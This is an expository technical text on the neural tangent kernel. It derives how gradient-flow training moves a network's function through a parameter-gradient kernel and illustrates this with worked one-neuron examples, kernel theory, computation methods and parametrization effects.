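# The neural tangent kernel: neural network training as a gradient flow on functions

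## Why study training in the space of functions?

The neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs, computed from the parameter gradients of a neural network, that governs how the network's outputs change during training by gradient descent. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and proved that it takes a fixed, computable form when the network is very wide. Training adjusts the network's parameters, but their result relies on studying the function from inputs to outputs that those parameters produce. This function is what matters to anyone using the network, and studying it makes some questions about training tractable that seem intractable in terms of the parameters.

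### A small network and how it trains

Consider a network with one hidden layer. It takes an input vector $x$ of $d$ numbers and passes it to $n$ neurons. Neuron $j$ forms a weighted sum $w_j \cdot x + b_j$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to it, for instance the rectifier $\sigma(u) = \max(0, u)$, known as ReLU. The output is a weighted sum of the results:

$$f_\theta(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

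The parameters $\theta$ are the vectors $w_j$ and the numbers $b_j$ and $a_j$, which make $n(d+2)$ numbers in total. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels and a thousand neurons, that is 786,000. The number $n$ is the width of the layer, and the factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the sum at a steady size as the width grows, provided the parameters start as independent standard Gaussian draws. A deep network has several hidden layers, each taking the previous layer's values as its input. We call $f_\theta$ the network function, and its output is a single number unless stated otherwise.

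Training requires $N$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a target $y_i$, and a loss that measures how badly the network fits them. The squared loss is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( f_\theta(x_i) - y_i \right)^2,$$

where the difference $f_\theta(x_i) - y_i$ is the residual at example $i$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeated small steps against its gradient, $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k)$, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate. As the steps shrink, the sequence of parameter values approaches a smooth curve, the solution of the differential equation

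$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\theta).$$

This is gradient flow, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats as an idealisation of small-step gradient descent rather than a different algorithm. Its advantage is that calculus applies directly. By the chain rule, $dL/dt = -\|\nabla L\|^2$, so the loss never rises, whereas guaranteeing this for finite steps requires extra conditions on the step size $\eta$.

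The loss falls as long as the gradient is nonzero, but the gradient can vanish where the network still fits the data badly. So we can't infer much about where the loss stops from the fact that it never rises.

### Convex in the function, non-convex in the parameters

The standard way to rule out bad stopping points is to show that the cost is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph. Any point where a convex cost has zero gradient is a global minimum, so a descent method cannot settle at a worse point.

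The squared loss is convex in the network's predictions, since each term is a parabola in one prediction. In the parameters it is generally non-convex, because the predictions depend on the parameters nonlinearly. A model with two parameters is enough to show this. Let $f(x) = a \cdot w \cdot x$ for a real input $x$, and train it on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 1$. The loss is

$$L(a, w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(aw - 1)^2.$$

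Flipping the signs of both $a$ and $w$ leaves their product, and hence the function, unchanged. So $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give zero loss. Their midpoint is $(0, 0)$, where the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. A convex loss would be at most zero there, so this loss is not convex.

Gradient flow can also get stuck at the midpoint. The gradient of $L$ has components $w(aw - 1)$ and $a(aw - 1)$, and both vanish at the origin, which is a saddle point from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. From any starting point with $w = -a$, the flow keeps $w = -a$ and shrinks both parameters towards zero, so the loss approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}$ rather than zero.

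We can also describe the same model by the function it computes, a line through the origin with slope $s = aw$. As a function of the slope, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - 1)^2$, a parabola with its minimum at $s = 1$. The two solutions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both correspond to this minimum, as does every other pair on the curve $aw = 1$, such as $(2, \tfrac{1}{2})$. The bad midpoint came from averaging two pairs of parameters that give the same function.

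Larger networks have more of this redundancy. Reordering the $n$ hidden neurons gives a different parameter vector but the same function. With ReLU, doubling $w_j$ and $b_j$ while halving $a_j$ does too.

Convexity alone does not solve the problem. In the run that starts with $w = -a$, the slope starts negative, rises to zero and stalls, although the parabola still descends at $s = 0$. Gradient descent takes the steepest direction in the parameters, but the resulting change in the function need not be steepest under any measure defined on functions alone, and it can be zero. Networks with more neurons present a second obstacle. A network of width $2n$ can compute the average of two functions that width-$n$ networks compute, but often no network of width $n$ can. The cost may therefore be convex over all functions while the functions available to the network form a curved subset.

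For these reasons the convexity of the loss long seemed to be of little use for analysing how networks train, and researchers studied the loss surface over the parameters instead. According to Jacot and colleagues' summary of that work, the surface is highly non-convex and has many saddle points that may slow training, though several results suggested that wide networks have few local minima much worse than the best one. Those results are encouraging, but they don't describe the path that training takes across the surface. The path also matters because many different functions may fit the training data perfectly when parameters far outnumber examples. As Zhao points out, whether training reaches a low loss is a separate question from which of those functions it reaches.

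### Function space and its blind spot

To follow the function itself, one needs a space for it to move in. Function space is the vector space of all functions from inputs to outputs; one can add two of its members or multiply one by a number. The network function $f_\theta$ is a single point in it, and training traces out a curve. The training loss becomes the functional cost

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( f(x_i) - y_i \right)^2,$$

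now defined for every function $f$, whether or not the network can compute it. This cost is convex, because averaging two functions averages their values at each training point.

Talk of steepest descent also needs a notion of length, and lengths and angles come from an inner product. Jacot and colleagues use the one that averages over the training inputs:

$$\langle f, g \rangle = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)\, g(x_i).$$

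The length of $f$ is then $\|f\| = \sqrt{\langle f, f \rangle}$, the root mean square of its values on the data. This length is a seminorm rather than a norm, because it is zero for every function that vanishes at the $N$ training inputs, while a norm is zero only for the zero function. With real training inputs 1 and 2, for example, the function $(x-1)(x-2)$ has length zero. Two functions that agree on the training inputs are therefore at distance zero from each other, even if they differ elsewhere.

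The same problem arises in the space $L^2$ of square-integrable functions, where it affects functions that differ only on a set of measure zero. The usual convention, which *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) explains, is to treat such functions as one. Here, this convention would reduce each function to its list of $N$ training predictions. That is enough to track the training loss, but it discards the predictions on new inputs, which are the reason for training the network.

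The functional cost has the same blind spot. If $f$ moves a small distance $\varepsilon$ in the direction of a function $g$, the cost changes by

$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( f(x_i) - y_i \right) g(x_i)$$

to first order. The residuals settle which way $f$ should move at the training inputs, and nothing in the expression bears on any other input. Yet when a real network trains, its outputs change everywhere at once, because every output depends on the same parameters. A description of training in function space therefore needs some rule that carries a correction at $x_i$ over to a new input $x$. A kernel supplies such a rule.

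### Kernels

A kernel is a symmetric function $K(x, x')$ of two inputs that one can read as a measure of their similarity. It must satisfy one condition. For any finite set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, form the $N$ by $N$ matrix with entries $K(x_i, x_j)$, the Gram matrix. This matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that $\sum_{i,j} c_i c_j K(x_i, x_j) \ge 0$ for every choice of numbers $c_1, \dots, c_N$. (Much of the kernel literature, including Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel methods in machine learning*, calls such kernels positive definite and adds "strictly" when the sum is zero only if every $c_i$ is zero and the inputs are distinct.)

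The condition holds if and only if some feature map $\varphi$ sends each input to a vector, possibly an infinitely long one, such that $K(x, x') = \langle \varphi(x), \varphi(x') \rangle$. An algorithm that uses only inner products between feature vectors can then use $K$ without computing the vectors.

The simplest example is the linear kernel on the real line, $K(x, x') = x x'$, with feature map $\varphi(x) = x$. For training inputs 1 and 2 the Gram matrix is

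$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its determinant is zero, so a line through the origin cannot fit arbitrary targets at both 1 and 2. The Gaussian kernel $K(x, x') = e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$ does not have this limitation. On the same two inputs, its Gram matrix has ones on the diagonal and about 0.61 off it. The eigenvalues are about 1.61 and 0.39, so the matrix is invertible. Hofmann and colleagues note that the Gaussian kernel is strictly positive definite, so its Gram matrix is invertible for any set of distinct inputs.

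Each kernel comes with its own space of functions. Fixing one argument of $K$ gives a function $K(\cdot, x)$ of the other. Take all finite combinations $f = \sum_i \alpha_i K(\cdot, x_i)$, where the points $x_i$ may lie anywhere in the input space, and define the inner product of $f$ with a second combination $g = \sum_j \beta_j K(\cdot, x'_j)$ as

$$\langle f, g \rangle_K = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \beta_j K(x_i, x'_j).$$

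Adding the limits of all sequences whose members draw ever closer together makes the space complete, and a complete space with an inner product is a Hilbert space. The result is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS, of $K$. Its name comes from the identity

$$f(x) = \langle f, K(\cdot, x) \rangle_K,$$

by which evaluating a function at a point amounts to taking an inner product. For the linear kernel the RKHS consists of the lines $f(x) = sx$, with norm $|s|$, which are the functions that the model $a \cdot w \cdot x$ computes. The general theory goes back to Aronszajn (1950), in *Theory of reproducing kernels*, and a theorem that bears his name together with Moore's gives every kernel exactly one such space.

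Unlike the seminorm, the RKHS norm is zero only for a function that is zero at every input, not just on the data. This follows from the identity above and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which together give $|f(x)|^2 \le K(x, x)\, \langle f, f \rangle_K$ at every input $x$. However, the RKHS contains only functions compatible with the kernel, and the choice of kernel determines which functions have small norm.

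Kernel regression finds the function in the RKHS that minimises the mean squared error on the data plus a penalty $c \|f\|_K^2$. *Geometric Learning with Positively Decomposable Kernels* (2023) uses the representer theorem to derive the solution $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$, with coefficients $\alpha = (K + NcI)^{-1} y$. In the formula for $\alpha$, $K$ is the Gram matrix, $N$ the number of data points, $I$ the identity matrix and $y$ the vector of targets.

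### What was known before June 2018

Two lines of work had already connected neural networks to kernels. One studied networks with random parameters. In the mid-1990s, Radford Neal showed that a network with one hidden layer and random weights becomes a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and a mean function and a covariance kernel specify it completely. Neal's result follows from the central limit theorem, because the output formula above is, at a given input, a sum of $n$ independent random terms divided by $\sqrt{n}$. His argument did not give the covariance kernel of the limit. Williams then calculated it in closed form for certain choices of nonlinearity and weight distribution in *Computing with infinite networks*.

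Extending this result to deep networks took another two decades. The neurons of a second hidden layer all draw on the same first-layer values, so at any finite width their weighted sums are only approximately Gaussian and depend on one another. The next layer therefore sums dependent terms, and the basic central limit theorem does not apply. In *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) proved the result with all layers widening together, for any nonlinearity that grows no faster than linearly.

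These theorems describe a network before training, or one that learns by Bayesian inference. In the Bayesian case, the prediction formula is that of kernel regression with a noise variance in place of $Nc$. The theorems do not cover gradient descent. Lee and colleagues found on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, that the accuracy of networks trained by gradient methods approached that of the matching Gaussian process as width increased. This was suggestive, but it described only the end results and gave no equation for the training process.

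The other line of work started with kernels and moved towards networks. To speed up kernel methods on large datasets, Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, mapped each input to a modest number of random features and trained a linear model on them. They designed the features so that inner products between feature vectors approximate a chosen kernel. A one-hidden-layer network becomes a model of this type if $w_j$ and $b_j$ stay fixed at their random starting values and only the output weights $a_j$ are trained. The model is then linear in its trainable parameters, so its squared loss is convex in them and gradient descent is easy to analyse. However, practitioners train all the layers, including the hidden layer that this model keeps fixed.

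Researchers had recently made progress on shallow networks in which every layer is trained, in particular through Mei, Montanari and Nguyen's analysis of two-layer networks at large width. As far as Jacot and colleagues knew, the dynamics of deep networks remained an open problem.

"Neural Tangent Kernel: Convergence and Generalization in Neural Networks" showed that when a network of any depth is trained by gradient flow, the function it computes descends the functional cost along a direction set by a kernel, the neural tangent kernel. This kernel spreads the corrections at the training inputs to all other inputs. In a finite network, it is random at the start and changes during training. The paper proved that as the hidden layers grow wide, the kernel converges to a deterministic limit that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters, and that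 it stays there while the network trains. In that limit the convexity of the cost becomes useful again, because a function that descends a convex cost through a fixed kernel reaches a global minimum whenever the kernel is positive definite on the training data.

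## How does a change in the parameters move the function?

Gradient flow determines how fast each parameter changes, and the chain rule converts those rates into the rate of change of the function at any input. This three-line calculation produces a kernel without anyone having to choose one.

### The chain rule, line by line

Take any loss that averages over the $N$ training points,

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big),$$

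where $\ell$ compares one prediction with its target. Write $c_i$ for the derivative of $\ell$ with respect to the prediction at $x_i$. For the squared loss, $\ell = \frac{1}{2}(f_\theta(x_i) - y_i)^2$ and $c_i$ is the residual. A positive $c_i$ means that the loss would fall if the prediction at $x_i$ went down.

Number the parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_P$. The loss depends on $\theta_p$ only through the $N$ predictions, so gradient flow moves this parameter at the speed

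$$\frac{d\theta_p}{dt} = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_p} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, \frac{\partial f_\theta(x_i)}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

Now pick any input $x$, whether or not it belongs to the training set. The prediction there changes because all $P$ parameters move at once:

$$\partial_t f(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} \frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_p} \, \frac{d\theta_p}{dt}.$$

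Write $\partial_p$ for the derivative with respect to $\theta_p$. Putting the parameter speeds into this sum and changing the order of summation gives

$$\partial_t f(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \sum_{p=1}^{P} \partial_p f_\theta(x)\; \partial_p f_\theta(x_i) \right] c_i.$$

The bracket is a function of two inputs, evaluated at the current parameters. It is the inner product of two parameter gradients, and *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) uses the name empirical tangent kernel for it:

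$$\Theta_t(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x'), \qquad \partial_t f(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, c_i.$$

This is a kernel in the full sense of the word, with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)$ as its feature map.

Each training point moves the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its own error and to the inner product of the gradients at $x$ and at that training point. The inner product is large when the gradients are long and point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposing directions. If the prediction at $x_i$ is too low, gradient flow on that one example raises it, along with the prediction at every $x$ whose gradient has a positive inner product with the gradient at $x_i$.

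For the network with one hidden layer, writing $u_j(x) = w_j \cdot x + b_j$ and $\dot\sigma$ for the derivative of $\sigma$, the definition works out to

$$\Theta_t(x, x') = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big[ \sigma(u_j(x))\, \sigma(u_j(x')) + a_j^2\, \dot\sigma(u_j(x))\, \dot\sigma(u_j(x'))\, (x \cdot x' + 1) \Big].$$

The first product comes from the output weights $a_j$, and the second from $w_j$ and $b_j$. With ReLU, both products are zero unless neuron $j$ is active on both inputs. So two inputs that activate entirely different neurons have no influence on each other.

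The derivation does not use the width $n$, so the identity is exact for a network with three neurons, for a very large one, and for any other model whose output is differentiable in its parameters. The loss can be any differentiable function, convex or not. ReLU has no derivative at zero, but Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) proved in *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* that the kernel still exists for all parameters and input pairs outside a set of measure zero.

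Infinite width comes in only when we ask how $\Theta_t$ behaves. The exact kernel is random at the start and changes during training, and Halverson (2026) calls it an unwieldy object in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. The identity also rewrites gradient flow without yet solving it, because the motion of $f$ depends on $\Theta_t$, which depends on $\theta$, and the function alone does not determine $\theta$.

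### One neuron, one training point

The model $f(x) = a \cdot w \cdot x$ is small enough to solve completely. Its gradient has two components, $\partial f/\partial a = wx$ and $\partial f/\partial w = ax$, so

$$\Theta_t(x, x') = (a^2 + w^2)\, x x'.$$

If we train the model on the single example $x = 1$, $y = 3$, starting from $a = w = 1$, its prediction at $x = 1$ is initially 1. The residual is $-2$ and the kernel value $\Theta_0(1, 1)$ is 2, so the prediction begins to rise at speed 4.

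To follow it further, note that gradient flow never changes the difference $a^2 - w^2$. The two parameters move at speeds $\dot a = (3 - aw)w$ and $\dot w = (3 - aw)a$, so $a\dot a$ and $w \dot w$ are equal. Here the difference starts at zero, which keeps $a = w$ throughout. Writing $f$ for the prediction at $x = 1$, this makes $a^2 + w^2 = 2f$, and the identity becomes

$$\dot f = 2f\,(3 - f), \qquad f(t) = \frac{3}{1 + 2e^{-6t}}.$$

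This is the logistic curve. The prediction rises from 1 towards 3 while the kernel grows from 2 towards 6. Freezing the kernel at its initial value instead gives $\dot f = 2(3 - f)$, whose solution is $f(t) = 3 - 2e^{-2t}$.

| Time | True prediction | Prediction with frozen kernel | True kernel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.25 | 2.07 | 1.79 | 4.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 2.26 | 5.46 |
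| 1 | 2.99 | 2.73 | 5.97 |

Both paths start at the same speed and end at the same place, but the frozen one falls behind because its kernel does not grow.

Training also moves the prediction at inputs outside the data. At $x = 2$ the kernel value is $\Theta_t(2, 1) = 2(a^2 + w^2)$, twice the value at the data point. The prediction there starts at 2, rises at an initial speed of 8, reaches 4.15 at $t = 0.25$ (3.57 with the frozen kernel) and approaches 6. At $x = -1$ the kernel value is negative, so the same training example pushes the prediction down, from $-1$ towards $-3$. The model can represent only lines through the origin, so the kernel changes each prediction in proportion to its input.

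Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved this model exactly for vector inputs, where $w$ is a vector and the conserved quantity is $a^2 - \|w\|^2$. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024) derives a conservation law of the same kind for each neuron of a larger network. In the scalar case the conserved difference $\delta = a^2 - w^2$ closes the logical gap, because

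$$a^2 + w^2 = \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4f^2}.$$

The kernel then depends only on the current prediction and a constant fixed at the start, so one can solve for the function without tracking the parameters, which is not possible for most networks.

### How fast the cost falls, and when it stalls

The motion of the predictions also gives the speed at which the training cost falls. The cost $C$ changes at the rate $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i c_i\, \partial_t f(x_i)$, and inserting the identity gives

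$$\frac{dC}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} c_i\, \Theta_t(x_i, x_j)\, c_j.$$

The double sum, divided by $N^2$, is the squared length of the loss gradient, so this agrees with the parameter-space rule $dL/dt = -\|\nabla L\|^2$. The new form is useful because it separates the errors from the network's capacity to respond to them. For example, *Early Stage Convergence and Global Convergence of Training Mildly Parameterized Neural Networks* (2022) starts from the same sum and bounds the entries of the Gram matrix to bound the gradient from below.

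Let $\lambda$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix of $\Theta_t$ on the training inputs. The double sum is at least $\lambda \sum_i c_i^2$, and for the squared loss $\sum_i c_i^2 = 2NC$. Hence

$$\frac{dC}{dt} \le -\frac{2\lambda}{N}\, C.$$

Whenever $\lambda$ is positive and the loss is above zero, the loss is decreasing. But if $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero quickly enough during training, the loss can still level off above zero.

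Suppose that the Gram matrix has a zero eigenvalue, with eigenvector $v$. Then $\sum_{i,j} v_i v_j \Theta_t(x_i, x_j) = \left\| \sum_i v_i \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i) \right\|^2 = 0$, so the gradients at the training points are linearly dependent. No small change of the parameters, by gradient descent or any other method, alters the combination $\sum_i v_i f(x_i)$ to first order, so errors in that direction remain. If the list of derivatives $(c_1, \dots, c_N)$ is a multiple of $v$, training stops without correcting those errors.

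Training of the one-neuron model can stop either because the model contains no better function or because the flow can't move towards one from the current parameters. For an example of the first case, suppose the training inputs are 1 and 2, both with target 3. The Gram matrix is that of the linear kernel multiplied by $a^2 + w^2$, and $v = (2, -1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero. From $a = w = 1$ the flow approaches the slope 1.8, where the residuals are $-1.2$ and $0.6$, a multiple of $v$. No line through the origin fits better. The second case occurs with the single example $x = 1$, $y = 3$ if training starts at the saddle point $a = w = 0$. The kernel is zero there, although the parameters $a = w = \sqrt{3}$ would fit the point exactly. A zero eigenvalue alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two cases.

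More generally, as Grigsby and colleagues showed, the rank of the Gram matrix equals the number of independent ways in which the training predictions can move. The rank cannot exceed $P$, so if a model has one output and fewer parameters than training points, its Gram matrix always has a zero eigenvalue. The limit is lower for ReLU networks, because their rescaling redundancy removes one direction for each hidden neuron. The network with 786,000 parameters and a thousand neurons therefore has at most 785,000 independent directions, however large the dataset. The number also varies with the parameter values. For a ReLU network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output, Grigsby and colleagues counted five directions at some settings of its seven parameters and two at others.

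Products of gradients had already served this purpose before 2018. In *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions*, Xie, Liang and Song (2016) studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer and output weights fixed at $+1$ or $-1$. They made the gradients at the training points the columns of a matrix $D$ and wrote the loss gradient as $Dr$, where $r$ lists the residuals divided by the number of examples. If the columns of $D$ are linearly independent, a zero loss gradient implies that every residual is zero. When the loss gradient is small but nonzero, they showed that the length of $r$ is at most the length of the loss gradient divided by the smallest singular value of $D$.

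The matrix $D^\top D$ is the Gram matrix of the tangent kernel for the hidden weights. Xie and colleagues related its eigenvalues to those of a fixed kernel that averages over random weights. They proved that, for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere and with enough neurons and input dimensions, the training loss is no more than a constant times the squared norm of the gradient at most settings of the weights. They suggested that randomly initialised weights would stay among these settings during training. Their theorem concerns the points where training might stop, and they did not derive an equation for how the function changes during training.

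### Several outputs

A network that sorts images into ten classes has ten outputs, one score per class. For a network with $q$ outputs, the gradient at $x$ becomes a matrix $J(x)$ with $q$ rows and $P$ columns, the Jacobian, and $c_i$ becomes a vector of $q$ derivatives. The same chain rule gives

$$\partial_t f(x) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, c_i, \qquad \Theta_t(x, x') = J(x)\, J(x')^\top.$$

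The kernel value is now a $q$ by $q$ matrix. Its entry in row $k$ and column $l$ is the inner product of the gradient of output $k$ at $x$ with the gradient of output $l$ at $x'$. Through the off-diagonal entries, an error in one class score at a training image can change a different class score at another input. Swapping the two inputs transposes the matrix. The Gram matrix for the whole training set has $Nq$ rows and $Nq$ columns.

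This form also applies beyond regression. In *Globally Convergent Variational Inference*, McNamara, Loper and Regier (2025) apply it to a network that outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, which approximates the posterior in a Bayesian model. Their loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. They average it over a distribution of inputs instead of a finite list, so an expectation replaces the average over training points, and the equation is otherwise the same.

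### Computing the kernel

Training does not require computing the kernel, since gradient descent updates the parameters, which determine the function. Researchers compute it to analyse a network or to measure similarity between inputs. The direct method uses backpropagation to find the gradient of each output at each input, stacks these gradients as the rows of a Jacobian $J$, and computes the Gram matrix $JJ^\top$. According to *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022), this takes on the order of $Nq$ passes through the network, plus $N^2 q^2 P$ operations for the multiplication. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, and even a modest network for it has around ten million parameters, so a single pair of images needs about $10^{13}$ multiplications.

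Novak and colleagues gave two ways to avoid computing the large product. One multiplies the kernel by a vector $v$ without storing $J$. A backward pass computes $J(x')^\top v$, and a forward pass of derivatives then applies $J(x)$ to the result. Repeating this for $q$ unit vectors recovers the full $q$ by $q$ matrix. This takes on the order of $N^2 q$ network passes, which is worthwhile when there are many outputs and few inputs.

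The other method uses the structure of individual layers. When a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a weight matrix, the gradient for each weight is an entry of $h$ times a backpropagated derivative. For a scalar output, the layer's contribution to the kernel is therefore the product of two inner products, one between the layer's inputs for the two examples and one between their vectors of backpropagated derivatives. In a layer of width $n$, two sums over $n$ terms replace one sum over $n^2$ weights. On ten-layer fully connected ReLU networks, this method handled models up to 64 times larger than the alternatives could.

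The size of the dataset remains a harder limit, because the number of kernel entries grows with $N^2$. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimated the computation and storage needed for ResNet50, a common image network, on all 1.3 million ImageNet images. Even with one number per pair of images, the kernel needs at least $4.2 \cdot 10^{19}$ operations and $1.69 \cdot 10^{12}$ stored entries, or nearly seven terabytes at four bytes each. Keeping all 1,000 outputs would multiply the entries by a million. To reduce both computation and storage, they replaced the dataset with a much smaller synthetic one and randomly projected the gradients into fewer dimensions. On a mid-sized image task, this cut both by a factor of up to about 100,000 while largely preserving predictive performance. They evaluated the kernel at the end of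 training rather than the start, which the definition also permits.

Another common way to reduce the computation is to replace the $q$ outputs with a single number and compute a "pseudo" kernel from its gradient. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026), a paper on a method for assigning credit to training examples, discusses this option because inverting the full Gram matrix takes time of order $(Nq)^3$. Novak and colleagues caution that the pseudo kernel is less reliable for predicting how well a network trains or generalises.

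Simpler methods are enough for smaller problems. *Neural Tangent Kernels for Complex Genetic Risk Prediction* (2025) describes using the PyTorch library to compute gradients for one block of samples at a time, which limits memory use, and then assembling the matrix from the blocks. The procedure then rescales the matrix so that all its diagonal entries are equal. The rescaled matrix is a convenient measure of genetic similarity, but it no longer gives the speeds at which the original network would train.

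### The same function with a different kernel

The kernel depends on how the parameters produce the function, as well as on the function itself. In the one-neuron model, $a = 2$ and $w = \frac{1}{2}$ give the same line as $a = w = 1$, but $a^2 + w^2$ is 4.25 instead of 2. On the example $x = 1$, $y = 3$, the prediction therefore starts to rise at speed 8.5 instead of 4. With $a = 10$ and $w = 0.1$ the line is again the same, but the kernel only grows from 100.01 to about 100.17 during training, whereas it triples when training starts from $a = w = 1$.

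With vector inputs the choice also affects where corrections go. For $f(x) = a\, w \cdot x$, the kernel is

$$\Theta_t(x, x') = a^2\, (x \cdot x') + (w \cdot x)(w \cdot x').$$

For two-dimensional inputs, the network with $a = 10$, $w = (0.1, 0)$ and the network with $a = 0.1$, $w = (10, 0)$ both return the first coordinate, so their outputs are identical on every input. But the kernel value between the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$ is 100 in the first network and 0.01 in the second. An error at $(1, 1)$ therefore has ten thousand times more effect on the output at $(0, 1)$ in the first network than in the second.

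The kernel depends on how the model is parametrized because gradient descent defines the length of a parameter change by a sum of squares. Rotating the parameter vector preserves these lengths and the kernel, but rescaling a parameter changes both. If a model replaces $\theta_p$ with $s\,\phi_p$ and trains $\phi_p$, the corresponding term of the kernel is multiplied by $s^2$. Giving $\theta_p$ its own learning rate multiplies the term by that rate, and Kunin and colleagues include such rates in their definition of the kernel.

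The same choice arises in practical networks. A common convention draws the weights that leave a layer of width $n$ from a Gaussian with variance $1/n$. Jacot and colleagues instead use standard Gaussian weights with an explicit factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The two conventions can represent the same functions, and the weights have the same effective size at the start. But with the explicit factor, the derivative with respect to each of these weights is $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller, so its term in the kernel is $n$ times smaller. This is why Jacot and colleagues could use a learning rate of 1.0 in their experiments and compare the behaviour to that of a conventional network of width 100 with a learning rate of 0.01. They also multiplied the biases by 0.1, which makes the bias terms of the kernel 100 times smaller and stops them from dominating.

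## In which Hilbert space is this a gradient flow?

The equation for $\partial_t f$ resembles gradient descent in function space, but a gradient exists only relative to an inner product. The cost by itself supplies a derivative, the linear map from a small change $h$ in the function to the first-order change in the cost:

$$DC_f(h) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, h(x_i).$$

The gradient is the function $g$ that satisfies $\langle g, h \rangle = DC_f(h)$ for every $h$. A small step along $-g$ lowers the cost more than any other step of the same length. Length depends on the inner product, so a different inner product gives a different $g$ for the same cost.

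Suppose the training inputs are 1 and 2, and the prediction is too high by 1 at the first and correct at the second, so $c = (1, 0)$. Under the inner product that averages over the data, the gradient has the values 1 and 0 at these inputs, and steepest descent lowers only the wrong prediction. In the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel, the gradient is $\frac{1}{2}K(\cdot, 1)$, with values 0.5 and 0.30. Steepest descent now lowers the correct prediction too, because in this space a function that changes sharply between neighbouring inputs has a large norm.

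With a fixed kernel, training is a gradient flow in the RKHS of that kernel. In the $L^2$ space of the data, training is a distorted version of the gradient flow, whether the kernel is fixed or changes during training. If the kernel changes, there is generally no single Hilbert space in which training is a gradient flow.

### Through the parameters and back

In the $L^2$ space of the data, the gradient is the function $d$ with values $d(x_i) = c_i$. Yang, in *A Brief Introduction to Neural Tangent Kernels*, takes this as the Hilbert space of the theory. Training does not follow $-d$, however. It follows $-Td$, where $T$ is the integral operator of the kernel:

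$$(Tg)(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Theta_t(x, x_i)\, g(x_i).$$

This operator is a product of two simpler maps. Let $J$ be the derivative of the map from parameters to functions, so that $(Jv)(x) = \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \cdot v$ is the change in the output at $x$ when the parameters move by a small step $v$. Its adjoint $J^*$ goes from functions to parameters and satisfies $v \cdot J^*g = \langle Jv, g \rangle$ for all $v$ and $g$. Writing out the inner product gives

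$$J^* g = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i)\, \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x_i), \qquad J^* d = \nabla L, \qquad J J^* = T.$$

So $J^*$ pulls the functional gradient back to the parameters, where it becomes the ordinary loss gradient. Gradient flow moves the parameters against it, and $J$ pushes that movement forward into a change of the function:

$$\partial_t f = -J J^* d.$$

The model $f(x) = a \cdot w \cdot x$ at $a = w = 1$, with training inputs 1 and 2 and target 3 for both, has residuals $-2$ and $-1$. Steepest descent in $L^2$ would raise the two predictions at speeds 2 and 1. Under gradient descent on the parameters, $J^*d = (-2, -2)$, so both parameters grow at speed 2. $J$ maps this to a change of $4x$ in the function, and the predictions rise at speeds 4 and 8. The prediction at input 2 rises faster despite its smaller error because the model can only produce lines through the origin.

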